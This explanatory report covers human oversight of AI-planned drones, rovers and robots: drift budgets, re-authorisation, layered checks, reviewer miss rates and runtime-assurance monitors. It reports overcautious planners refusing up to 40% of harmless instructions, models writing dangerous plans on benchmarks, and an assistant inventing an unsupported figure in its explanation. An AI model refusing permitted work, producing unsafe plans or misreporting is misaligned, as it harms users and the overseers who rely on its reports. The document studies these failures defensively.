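A limit in metres cannot detect a change of order, because d is zero whenever the drone visits the same points, in any order. The vineyard drone's reordering moved no waypoints, but it brought the spraying beside the school forward by an hour and a quarter. A mandate therefore needs a separate limit for each quantity that matters. If the mandate had limited changes in each vineyard's spraying time to 15 minutes, the drone would have needed a person's approval for the new order.

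A revision that passes the acceptance rule may still fail in practice. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model replanned missions for a simulated robot, and a checking program found every plan valid. But the robot completed only four of five missions of one type and three of five of another, because it sometimes could not carry out a valid plan from where it stood. The acceptance rule sets what the drone may try, so the drone also needs a fallback for when the attempt fails.

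### How ten small changes add up

Suppose low sun causes glare in the drone's camera, and the model shifts the rest of the route 8 metres downstream for a better angle. The picture improves a little, so the model repeats the shift, making ten shifts in all.

Banning any single revision of more than 10 metres would not keep the drone inside the corridor. Each of the ten changes is within that limit, but together they move the route 80 metres downstream, which puts it 30 metres outside the corridor and 20 metres past the rowing club's landing stage. Drawing the corridor around the latest route would not help either, because the corridor would move with the drone.

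Under the acceptance rule, the sum is 48 metres after six changes. The seventh would bring it to 56, so the drone has to request the inspector's approval while it is still inside the corridor.

A corridor fixed to the approved route would also have stopped the seventh change. The budget is stricter than the corridor because the sum of the steps can never be smaller than the direct distance from start to finish. If the drone had shifted five times downstream and twice back, it would be only 24 metres from the approved route, but the steps would still add up to 56 metres and it would have to ask. Such requests could be a nuisance where barges come and go. In that case, the designer could measure only the direct distance, d(p₀, pₙ), and accept that the route may keep shifting within the corridor indefinitely. In most cases the stricter limit seems worth the extra requests, since a person should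 probably review a route that needs seven changes in one morning.

Zhu and Wang prove a more general result with an example from software. An agent is repairing a failed update to a website. It may select a new version that nobody has reviewed, and it may send visitors to the selected version, but it may not do both until someone has reviewed the version. A checker that only compares the current action with a fixed list of allowed actions cannot enforce this rule. "Send visitors" is the same action whether or not the version has been reviewed, so the checker must either allow it in both cases or block it in both.

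Zhu and Wang instead test each change of plan against everything the agent has done and could still do. In 96 paired test cases, their system kept all 48 drifting agents out of forbidden states and let all 48 harmless ones finish. A rival checker that tracked the sequence of actions, but not resources or whether its information was still current, let every operation through in 11 cases. The tests used software tasks in a small, fully described world. They exclude unmodelled physical consequences, and a drone over a river can cause many of these.

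### What should trigger re-authorisation

Some approvals should lapse even though the machine has proposed nothing new. A fairly complete list of triggers for the bridge drone would be:

- A revision breaks a limit, adds an action or resource, or changes the goal.
- The total deviation exceeds its budget.
- An assumption in the mandate stops being true.
- The mandate expires before the job is done.
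- Someone changes the machine, for example by installing a new model or giving it a new tool.
- The checking software cannot tell whether a revision is acceptable.

If the council reopens the riverside path at 10:00, the drone should stop and ask, even though the inspector approved its exact route. Zhu and Wang's system also suspends an agent when a fact behind an approval changes. But the step they call reauthorisation is a fresh calculation by the checker, and the system requires a person's approval only for a change to the original task. That would not be enough for the drone, because although the checker can establish that the path is open, the inspector has to decide whether the flight is still worth the risk to walkers.

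*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang, 2026) addresses changes to the machine itself. An agent that has picked up new skills since its approval may no longer be the agent that the user assessed. Zhang proposes that the user set a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start. The agent can gain authority up to that ceiling when it meets set conditions on evidence, and it can lose authority freely, but evidence that the agent produces can never raise the ceiling. For example, a drone with forty clean flights might be allowed a corridor of 50 metres instead of 30 if the inspector had set 50 as the maximum, but its flight record could not raise that maximum to 60.

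European drone law already uses re-authorisation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), a drone needs an authorisation for each flight in "U-space" airspace. The company that issues the authorisation states how far the drone may deviate from its authorised flight, and an operator who cannot stay within those limits must request a new one. The company can also change or withdraw an authorisation during the flight, for instance when a crewed aircraft nearby is in an emergency. Member states can choose to require a monitoring service that alerts operators to deviations.

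These thresholds are meant to keep drones apart, because the company accepts a flight only if it does not cross another authorised flight in space and time. They do not protect a playground, so a drone could stay within them and still go against the operator's reasons for approving the flight.

### When nobody answers

A request for re-authorisation may go unanswered because the radio link has failed or the inspector is on the phone. The drone can then hold its position, return, or continue with some of its work.

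Holding gives the person time and keeps most options open, but it drains a drone's battery. If hovering uses 4% of the bridge drone's battery a minute, a drone at 52% can wait five and a half minutes before it reaches the 30% limit. Replanning uses battery too. In one of *EvoPlan*'s two types of mission, each recovery took 50 to 80 seconds, in which time this drone would use 3 to 5% of its battery. Some machines cannot safely hold at all. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A rover on Mars can usually stand still safely, and it must wait at least six minutes for even an immediate answer, because signals have to travel to Earth and back.

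Returning ends the risk at the site and brings the machine back to people who can examine it, but the job remains unfinished and the way back may be unsafe. For example, if the drone stopped because walkers are on the riverside path, it should not fly home above that path. The mandate should specify a second route or landing place for that case.

A machine can reasonably continue with the parts of its plan that a person has already approved and that the open question does not affect. If a drone needs approval to leave its corridor to photograph pier 5, it could skip that pier and photograph the others from their approved positions. But a question about whether the wind is too strong affects every pier, so the drone should not continue.

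The drone should never carry out the revision just because time has run out. If a system treats two minutes of silence as approval, no human is in the loop for that decision. For the bridge, the best plan is probably to hold for two minutes, then continue with any unaffected piers, or return if there are none. The EU regulation requires drone operators to prepare contingency measures and make them available to the company that authorises their flights, which helps others anticipate what a drone will do when it loses contact.

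### Orders for machines out of contact

Some plans assume that no person will answer. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from Britain's defence laboratory, adds jammed communications and information overload to Devitt's reasons why live supervision may be impossible. Control may then have to be set in advance, through limits on time, place and behaviour, predetermined responses, and criteria for aborting the mission. The people who set these controls have to foresee moral and legal complications as well as practical ones.

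Devitt's advance control directive is a document for this purpose. Like the inspector's mandate, it specifies the types of mission, their parameters and the conditions in which the machine may operate. It also covers the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records to keep. It assigns the manufacturer responsibility for functions it designed, and the commander responsibility for behaviour the commander authorised. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

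A directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help if doing so would reveal its position. A human captain could decide on the spot, but if an autonomous vessel will be out of contact, its directive has to include the answer before it sails.

This approach is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt admits that much evidence suggests these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. But he argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a subset of functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. This is true of a machine that follows fixed instructions, but when a language model can rewrite the plan in the field, the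 argument holds only if separate software enforces the directive.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on directives that software can check. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints* (2017), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue that people can supervise machines ethically without constant communication if the mission orders include constraints such as no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions. Each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or "constraint". "Constraint" can mean that completing the phase would be unethical in the current conditions, that time has run out, or that the result is unclear. The orders specify what comes next after each outcome.

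*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) develops the method for vessels at sea. In its example, an underwater vehicle has five goals: search one area, take a sample there, search a second area, meet another vehicle, and go to the recovery point. One constraint is that it must stay either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. The orders contain no loops, so five goals with three possible results each allow at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences, and branching reduces the number further. An officer can review them all before launch. This supports the group's demand that a single, legally accountable person be able to understand and authorise the whole mission.

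The group's software also checks whether the orders are logically coherent. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* describes the whole process and applies it to four naval scenarios. The process starts with writing orders that both people and machines can read, then moves to the coherence check, and ends with simulation. In a 2020 presentation of the same title, Brutzman and Blais say the aim is confidence that distant machines will do what they are told and not do what they are forbidden to do.

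The complete check covers the order of the goals, not every way a vehicle might search an area. It would also lose its value if a language model could add a sixth goal along the way. A workable compromise is to let the model revise the route within a goal but not change the list of goals or their three exits. This roughly matches the line between rerouting and the revisions that need a person.

### How tight should the limits be?

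With a budget of 10 metres, the bridge drone would have had to ask at its second change of route, but with 200 metres it could have photographed the rowing club all morning without asking. Tight limits catch more mistakes but also cause more interruptions, and a person who answers the same harmless question twenty times will soon stop reading it.

One remedy is to shape the limits around what they protect. The rowing club is downstream, so the inspector could allow 30 metres on that side and 150 metres upstream, where there is only water. This would let the drone move more freely while making the club safer. Setting such limits requires local knowledge that a default setting doesn't include.

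*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests two further ways to reduce the conflict. First, learning enough to choose a plan often takes less access than carrying it out, so a person can authorise limited exploration and then decide separately on any wider permission. For example, the bridge drone might make one pass at a safe distance and then submit a single request covering every pier that needs a closer look. Second, when several actions belong to one decision the person has already made, they need no new approval. Both ideas would reduce the number of questions without widening what the machine may do unasked. The paper lists them as directions for research, so how much they would help in practice is still unclear.

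### Why "significant change" is hard to define

The significance of a change depends on its consequences, and its size is a poor guide to those. Moving the drone two metres can take it from above the river to above the path, while moving it 45 metres upstream may affect nobody. This makes it hard to apply a simpler mandate that just requires the machine to ask before any significant change.

Aircraft certification faces the same problem when a manufacturer alters an approved design. *21.A.90A Scope*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that classing a change as major or minor determines its approval route. The classification depends on whether the change has an "appreciable effect" on airworthiness, and EASA has had to publish guidance on what that phrase means. For a related decision, EASA sorts changes into substantial, significant and not significant, and supplies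 tables of typical examples for different kinds of aircraft, engines and propellers, evidently because a definition alone was not enough.

Two parts of the aviation rules also suit machines that revise their plans. The text quoted by the aviation training provider Sassofia requires the agency to judge each change in the context of all previous relevant design changes. It also makes a change automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The first provision guards against drift, even when a person approves each change. An inspector who agrees to five shifts of 40 metres resets the budget each time, and should therefore see the distance from the original route as well as from the latest one. Under the second, whether a change is significant depends on what people relied on when they gave their approval, which they cannot learn by measuring the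 route.

But aircraft engineers can argue over a doubtful case before anyone flies the new design, whereas the drone has to classify its revision in seconds. It can detect a failed assumption only if someone wrote the assumption down and a sensor or a message can report the failure. The inspector will miss some assumptions at first, but a review after each flight can reveal them. If a revision passed the rule but the inspector would have refused it, a limit is probably missing. A limit may be too tight if the inspector approved a string of requests without hesitation.

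## Checking and approving the plan before it runs

A plan can follow its mandate and still get the machine into trouble, because the model misread a map or the mandate left something out. The model's route can go through five checks before the bridge inspector launches the drone. The checks start out quick and narrow, then become slower and account for more real-world conditions.

| Check | What it can catch at the bridge | What it misses |
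|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | A call to a function the drone lacks | A well-formed order to photograph the wrong bridge |
| Comparison with the limits | A leg above the road | Anything the mandate leaves out, such as a regatta that morning |
| Simulation | A headwind that drains the battery before pier 12 | Whatever the simulator leaves out, such as new scaffolding |
| Independent planner | A misread map, or a needless detour | Mistakes in the data or the goal that both planners share |
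| Human reading | The regatta, if the inspector knows about it | Faults that don't show on the screen, or that look normal |

### What software can check

The syntax check is the simplest, and a plan that fails it can go straight back to the model. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft that approach one another, has a language model translate an operator's command into a fixed structure and leave blank any field that the command does not support. If the result fails verification, the software sends the model a message in the same conversation so that it can correct its answer. This loop uses few resources, but it catches only errors that the program can detect, so a plan can pass the check and still be wrong.

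The next check compares the plan with the mandate, using formulas like the one for the drone's battery, and it works only if those formulas are right. RoboGuard, a safety filter for robots, uses a language model to write safety rules and software to test the plan against them. When *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested it with harmful instructions, every harmful plan that got through did so because the model had written a rule incorrectly. Another system, SafePlan, runs several checks in a row, but all of them compare the plan with a specification that nothing has screened for safety, so in practice they amount to one check. The inspector's time is therefore better spent approving the rules than adding programs that apply them.

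Simulation tests what the plan would do in a model of the world. Because real conditions vary, one run is rarely enough. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner for a rover with 24 hours to explore one area of the Moon. The planned route should take 20.15 hours. The researchers simulated it 200 times with random variations in the rover's speed, and 199 runs finished in time. A single run would almost certainly have missed the late finish. But the runs varied only the rover's speed, and a simulation that leaves out soft ground won't show the rover getting stuck in it, however many times it is run.

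An independent planner plans the same job by another method, and a program or a person compares the two results. A conventional route planner pairs well with a language model because the two tend to make different errors. Asking the same model to improve its own plan is a poor substitute. In a user study of AI-written plans, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found signs that such refinement raised people's trust in the plan without helping them judge whether it was correct.

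A second language model is a more independent checker, but someone has to check its work too. The lunar rover researchers had two models grade an AI assistant's answers about the rover's plans, and compared the grades with their own labels on 50 answers. The grades from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 matched the researchers' labels 87.8% of the time. Those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 50% of the time, which was slightly worse than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each label was.

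### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

The best-known AI plans to go through such checks are the routes Claude drafted for NASA's Perseverance rover, which followed them along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars on 8 and 10 December 2025. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, described the work in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), as did Claude's developer in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

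Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and knowledge gained from years of driving the rover. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised its waypoints. It also wrote the commands in a language developed for earlier Mars rovers.

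The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes this mainly as a test of whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

People also reviewed the plans, with information that Claude lacked. Images from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes all the changes as minor. NASA nevertheless introduced the route as one made "without the input of human route planners", which could be true only of the first draft.

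The engineers sent the plans to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, and the longer drive took two and a half hours. Nobody on Earth could steer the rover because the signal delay was about twenty minutes.

Separate software called AutoNav, not Claude, steered Perseverance between waypoints. As the rover drives, AutoNav photographs the ground, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and chooses a path to the next waypoint. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of the distance it has covered. An animation of the second AI-planned drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated from moment to moment.

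| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which data the planner received | JPL's engineers |
| The draft waypoints and commands | Claude, on Earth |
| Changes to the draft, and whether to send it | JPL's engineers |
| The path between waypoints | AutoNav, on the rover |

People at JPL oversaw the waypoints but not the path between them, as they had before the AI planner was introduced. Claude took over drafting the plan, but people still decided whether to send it.

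The drivers' correction also mattered more than its size suggests, because software can easily miss sand. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Perseverance's onboard planner assesses ground by its shape, but wheels may still slip on ground with a safe shape. The team used records of 45 kilometres of the rover's driving to train a model that predicts slip from camera images. It scored 0.874 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Until a rover carries a similar model, a person who recognises sand in a photograph provides a check that AutoNav's map of shapes does not.

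### What two drives cannot show

Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often the model's routes are safe. If half of a planner's routes failed, it would still complete two in a row one time in four. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of routes fail would take 149 drives without a failure, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Even that assumes the drives are independent and cross terrain typical of later ones.

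Perseverance also drove the corrected routes, with AutoNav steering around obstacles. The drives therefore tested a model, engineers, a simulator and a navigation program working together. They cannot show what would have happened if the engineers had sent Claude's draft unchanged, or whether human planners would have done better on the same ground. They also did not test whether a language model can revise a plan in the field, because Claude finished its work before the rover moved.

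Neither organisation's account states how often Claude recognised hazards correctly, and the engineers' statement that it will halve route-planning time is an estimate. NASA seems not to have announced another AI-planned drive since. Its October 2026 article on the distance record describes AutoNav steering between waypoints that planners on Earth select, and does not credit an AI model with choosing them.

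### How often models write unsafe plans

The more faulty plans a planner produces, the more the checks have to catch. Zhang, Qu and colleagues built the DESPITE benchmark to measure this (*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, 2026). It contains 12,279 tasks, each with a hidden danger that the planner can infer from the description. In one, the planner is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is unsafe, while shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal safely. A program checks each plan against rules such as "danger if the knife is on the table and a child is near the table", so the verdict does not depend on another model's opinion.

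The researchers ran 23 models on a harder set of 1,044 tasks. The best planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, yet about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among the five models that completed more than 90% of the tasks, the share of workable plans that were also safe ranged from 48% to 81%. Checking only whether a plan was valid would have let all the dangerous plans through.

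Zhang and colleagues found that one product predicts the results closely:

S ≈ F × I

Here S is the share of tasks that a model completes safely, F is the share it completes at all, and I is the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has an F of 52.5% and an I of 52.0%. The formula gives about 27% safe plans, which leaves about 25% that work but are dangerous. If the model's planning became perfect and its danger avoidance stayed the same, safe plans would rise to 52%, but dangerous plans that a robot could carry out would rise to 48%. The 18 open models showed a similar pattern, with planning improving greatly from the smallest to the largest while danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57%.

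These models have since had several successors, and three of the commercial ones already reached 71% to 81% on danger avoidance, so the rates don't show how current products would perform. Each task was also designed to include a danger, unlike most warehouse jobs. Still, planning skill and caution can improve at different speeds, and a buyer who sees only that a model plans well may assume it is also cautious.

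Making a planner more cautious can make it worse at safe tasks. *MADRA* (2025) reports tests in which older robot planners rejected fewer than 10% of unsafe household instructions. Prompting a model to reason about safety raised rejections to 85%, but the model also rejected up to 40% of harmless instructions, and success on safe tasks fell to 32%. The paper's own method, in which several models debate the risk before the robot acts, rejected 92% of unsafe instructions and succeeded on 73% of safe tasks. A planner that refuses too much is also a safety problem for supervisors, because staff will look for ways around it.

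When a vision-language-action model runs a robot, people can check only the instruction in advance. *HazardArena* (2026) tested such a model on a real robot arm, training it only on safe tasks and then giving it matched unsafe ones, with 100 trials per condition. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones, so it had learned the movements without learning when to withhold them. Adding examples of refusal to the training sharply reduced the hazardous completions. Some hazardous attempts had failed through clumsiness, such as dropping the object, so a low rate of completed harm does not show that the robot rarely attempted it.

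### The arithmetic of layered checks

Several imperfect checks can together let very few faulty plans through, provided they miss different things. The share of all plans that are faulty and still pass is

f × s × r

where f is the share of plans that are faulty, s is the share of the faulty plans that simulation misses, and r is the share of what is left that the human reviewer misses. Suppose 2% of plans are faulty and simulation misses 10% of those. The table follows 10,000 plans with two values of r.

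| | Reviewer misses 30% of what simulation missed | Reviewer misses 90% of what simulation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans written | 200 | 200 |
| Left after simulation | 20 | 20 |
| Left after human review | 6 | 18 |
| Share of all plans | 0.06% | 0.18% |

Both columns could describe the same reviewer. Suppose the operator tests the reviewer on all 200 faulty plans, and the reviewer misses 60, or 30%. If those misses are spread evenly, 6 fall among the 20 plans that simulation also missed. But if the reviewer and the simulator tend to miss the same faults, 18 may fall among those 20, and the other 42 among the 180 that simulation catches. The reviewer's overall miss rate is 30% in both cases, but 18 faulty plans reach the machine in the second case, compared with 6 in the first.

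Checks that rely on the same information tend to miss the same problems. If the simulator and the inspector's screen both use last year's map of the bridge, neither shows the new scaffolding. The inspector may also read less carefully after the simulator passes the plan. At JPL, the reviewers had photographs from the ground that Claude had not seen, and that sort of difference keeps r low.

How often the planner is wrong matters just as much. If 28% of plans were faulty, as they were for the best planner on DESPITE, the faulty plans that the same two reviewers let through would make up 0.84% and 2.52% of all plans. No realistic reviewer can make up for a planner that is wrong that often, so a better model or tighter limits would have to come first.

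### What human reviewers miss

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewers may likewise approve flawed plans if "accept" takes one tap and "reject" opens a form with six fields.

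The closest evidence on plans that have already passed automatic checks comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks with a visible warning in two, and contained a defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

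Participants readily identified the faults that came with a warning, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 usable cases with a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company that asks its reviewers how certain they are will learn little about what they have missed. The share missed, r in the formula, was 61%. At that rate, reviewers would approve 12 of the 20 faulty plans, or 0.12% of all plans. Reviewing code in a laboratory isn't the same as reviewing a robot's route, but in both cases the software has reported success and only a person's own inquiry can show otherwise.

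Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven members each. Experience with AI agents did not help. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Seeing a failure seemed to make them more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

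Automation bias is not inevitable, however. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker where experts did their real tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. JPL's drivers had a strong reason, because they were responsible for an irreplaceable rover. A contractor who approves forty spraying plans an hour may behave more like an online worker, whatever their training.

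Reviewers can also improve a plan without learning when to distrust it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people took part in an AI assistant's planning and step-by-step execution. Their involvement helped fix imperfect plans and wrong actions, but it did not make their trust match the quality of the results. Plans looked plausible because they were well written.

Explanations are a common remedy, and in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* they made people more accurate at judging plans. But the explanation may itself be wrong. The lunar rover researchers asked their assistant how much spare time the plan left. With GPT-5.4, it correctly answered 3.85 hours. With Claude Opus 4.8, it added that one drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours of the buffer, a figure that none of its tools had supplied. Even the better version of the assistant, which could consult the planner and the mission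 documents, had support for only about 91% of its factual claims. A reviewer who relies on the explanation should be able to click from each number to its source.

A subtler drawback of AI-written reviews is that they can redirect a human reviewer's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which this happened to expert developers. With reviews from a language model, the developers found more minor faults but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

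The operator of a machine can measure r directly by slipping plans with known faults into the reviewer's queue. The faults have to be ones that simulation misses, or the test will measure the wrong thing. The software must also keep these plans from reaching the machine, even if the reviewer approves them. Visible failures had a brief effect in the programming study, which suggests that such tests might also keep reviewers alert, but eleven cases after a gap are too few to show how often the tests would be needed.

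### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial tools by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm these tools cause.

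In the bridge example, a council might hesitate to buy a drone whose planned routes often stray over the road. The vendor would answer that an inspector approves every route. If the council then bought the drone and it fell on a car, the vendor would point to the inspector's approval.

Adding a reviewer could make matters worse if the developer becomes less careful because somebody will look at the plans anyway. With the numbers above, a reviewer who misses 90% of the faulty plans that simulation missed cuts the number getting through from 20 to 18 in 10,000. If the developer's carelessness means simulation misses 11.2% of faulty plans instead of 10%, about 20 get through again, as many as with no reviewer. If it misses 15%, 27 get through.

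Defenders of human review argue that the evidence is less bleak for experts who do their own work, as the survey of automation-bias studies found. They also argue that a reviewer of robot plans has more to go on than someone predicting whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Nobody can test that prediction in advance, but engineers can simulate a route, measure a clearance and look at a photograph of the sand. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, as democracies do with officials.

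Green's own remedy is closer to these replies than the criticism suggests. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green would allow human reviewers but objects to assuming that they are effective. For a machine that acts on AI-written plans, the equivalent requirement is to measure r before counting the reviewer as a safeguard. Few operators seem likely to have measured it. Until they do, they would be prudent to assume that the reviewer catches little of what simulation misses, and to ask whether the machine would still be safe enough.

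### Approving one plan or a class of plans

A person can also approve a whole class of plans at once. For example, the inspector might authorise photographs of the twelve piers in any order, within the corridor, between 9:00 and 11:00. The drone can then choose or change the order without asking, so reviewers aren't worn down by too many requests.

Perseverance has worked somewhat like this for years. Until October 2023, the team on Earth set the times of the rover's activities. Since then, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule on the spot to fit current conditions and how long each activity really takes. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. The December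 drives mixed the two kinds of approval. Engineers approved one particular list of waypoints, and with it every path that AutoNav might choose between them. In the sandy corridor, the drivers in effect made that class of paths smaller by placing the waypoints closer together.

A reviewer usually can't read every plan in a class. A drone visiting twelve piers, for example, could do so in 479,001,600 different orders. For some limits, it is enough to check the worst case. If the longest permitted route brings the drone home with 30% of its battery left, every shorter route will leave at least that much in the same wind. Other limits have no obvious worst case, because the danger depends on who is on the river and when.

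Small changes within a class can matter. In the lunar rover study, the recommended plan took 20.15 hours. When the researchers forced the planner to use a worse order for the drill sites, the plan took 24.45 hours, which exceeded the 24-hour limit. An approval of "these drill sites, in any order" would have included that plan, so software would have to test each chosen order against the limit.

A random sample of the class may not represent the plans that the model chooses. The model looks for plans that are quick or use few resources, and those may lie at the edge of the class, where the margins are thinnest. If 149 randomly chosen plans all pass, an assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the class are faulty, but the model could still choose faulty plans more often than that. The sample should come from plans that the model actually writes in varied conditions, with extra tests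 near each limit.

The greatest drawback of class approval is that no one reads each plan, so a school that no limit mentions could go unnoticed. Class approval therefore suits repeated work, where earlier reviews have already turned unwritten reasons into limits. For a first flight at a new bridge, or any job where a mistake could kill someone, the inspector should read the actual plan, and the drone should request approval again before it changes the order.

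## Enforcing the limits while the machine acts

Checks before launch miss some faulty plans, and a machine that revises its plan in the field may act on steps that no reviewer has seen. Separate software can still enforce the machine's limits while it moves, an approach engineers call runtime assurance. The software checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would break a limit. It can do this even if the planner is unreliable or its workings are unknown.

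The method also works when a person is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Without having to identify why the aircraft was diving, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

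### The Simplex architecture

Many such systems follow a design called the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 article by Lui Sha.

Take a driverless vehicle that carries drums around a factory site on routes written by a language model. Many times a second, its software goes through these steps:

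1. The untrusted controller, which follows the model's route, proposes a command such as "hold 5 metres a second".
2. The runtime monitor predicts the position and speed that would result.
3. The switching rule tests whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the verified fallback takes over and brakes.

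The test in step 3 has to look ahead. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which satisfy every limit now, from recoverable states, in which the fallback can keep satisfying them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable.

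The designer must also decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), that controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. A "latched" system waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Latching seems better when a language model wrote the plan, because the vehicle would otherwise stop at the gate, resume the same faulty route and stop again.

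Simplex is attractive because engineers need to verify only its simple parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. That suits language models, which providers may update between jobs.

But the safety guarantee then depends on the simple parts, the monitor and the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash in either simple part removes the guarantee. The fallback can be an unverified program, as long as the monitor checks each recovery path before the machine relies on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this arrangement is safe. If the fallback fails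 to produce a new path that passes the check, the machine follows the last one that did.

### ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard

Aviation authorities normally want evidence from the design stage that each component works. Nobody can yet supply such evidence for a language model. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers an alternative for drones and some other aircraft, which may contain an unproven "complex function" if proven components keep its effects within bounds.

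| Part in the standard | Job | On the drone that inspects the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft | The language model and the software that follows its route |
| Input manager | Checks that data are valid and consistent | Rejects a compass reading of 400 degrees |
| Safety monitor | Detects trouble and selects a response | Compares the drone's position and speed with its corridor |
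| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Disconnects the route-following software |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Hovers, then flies back and lands |

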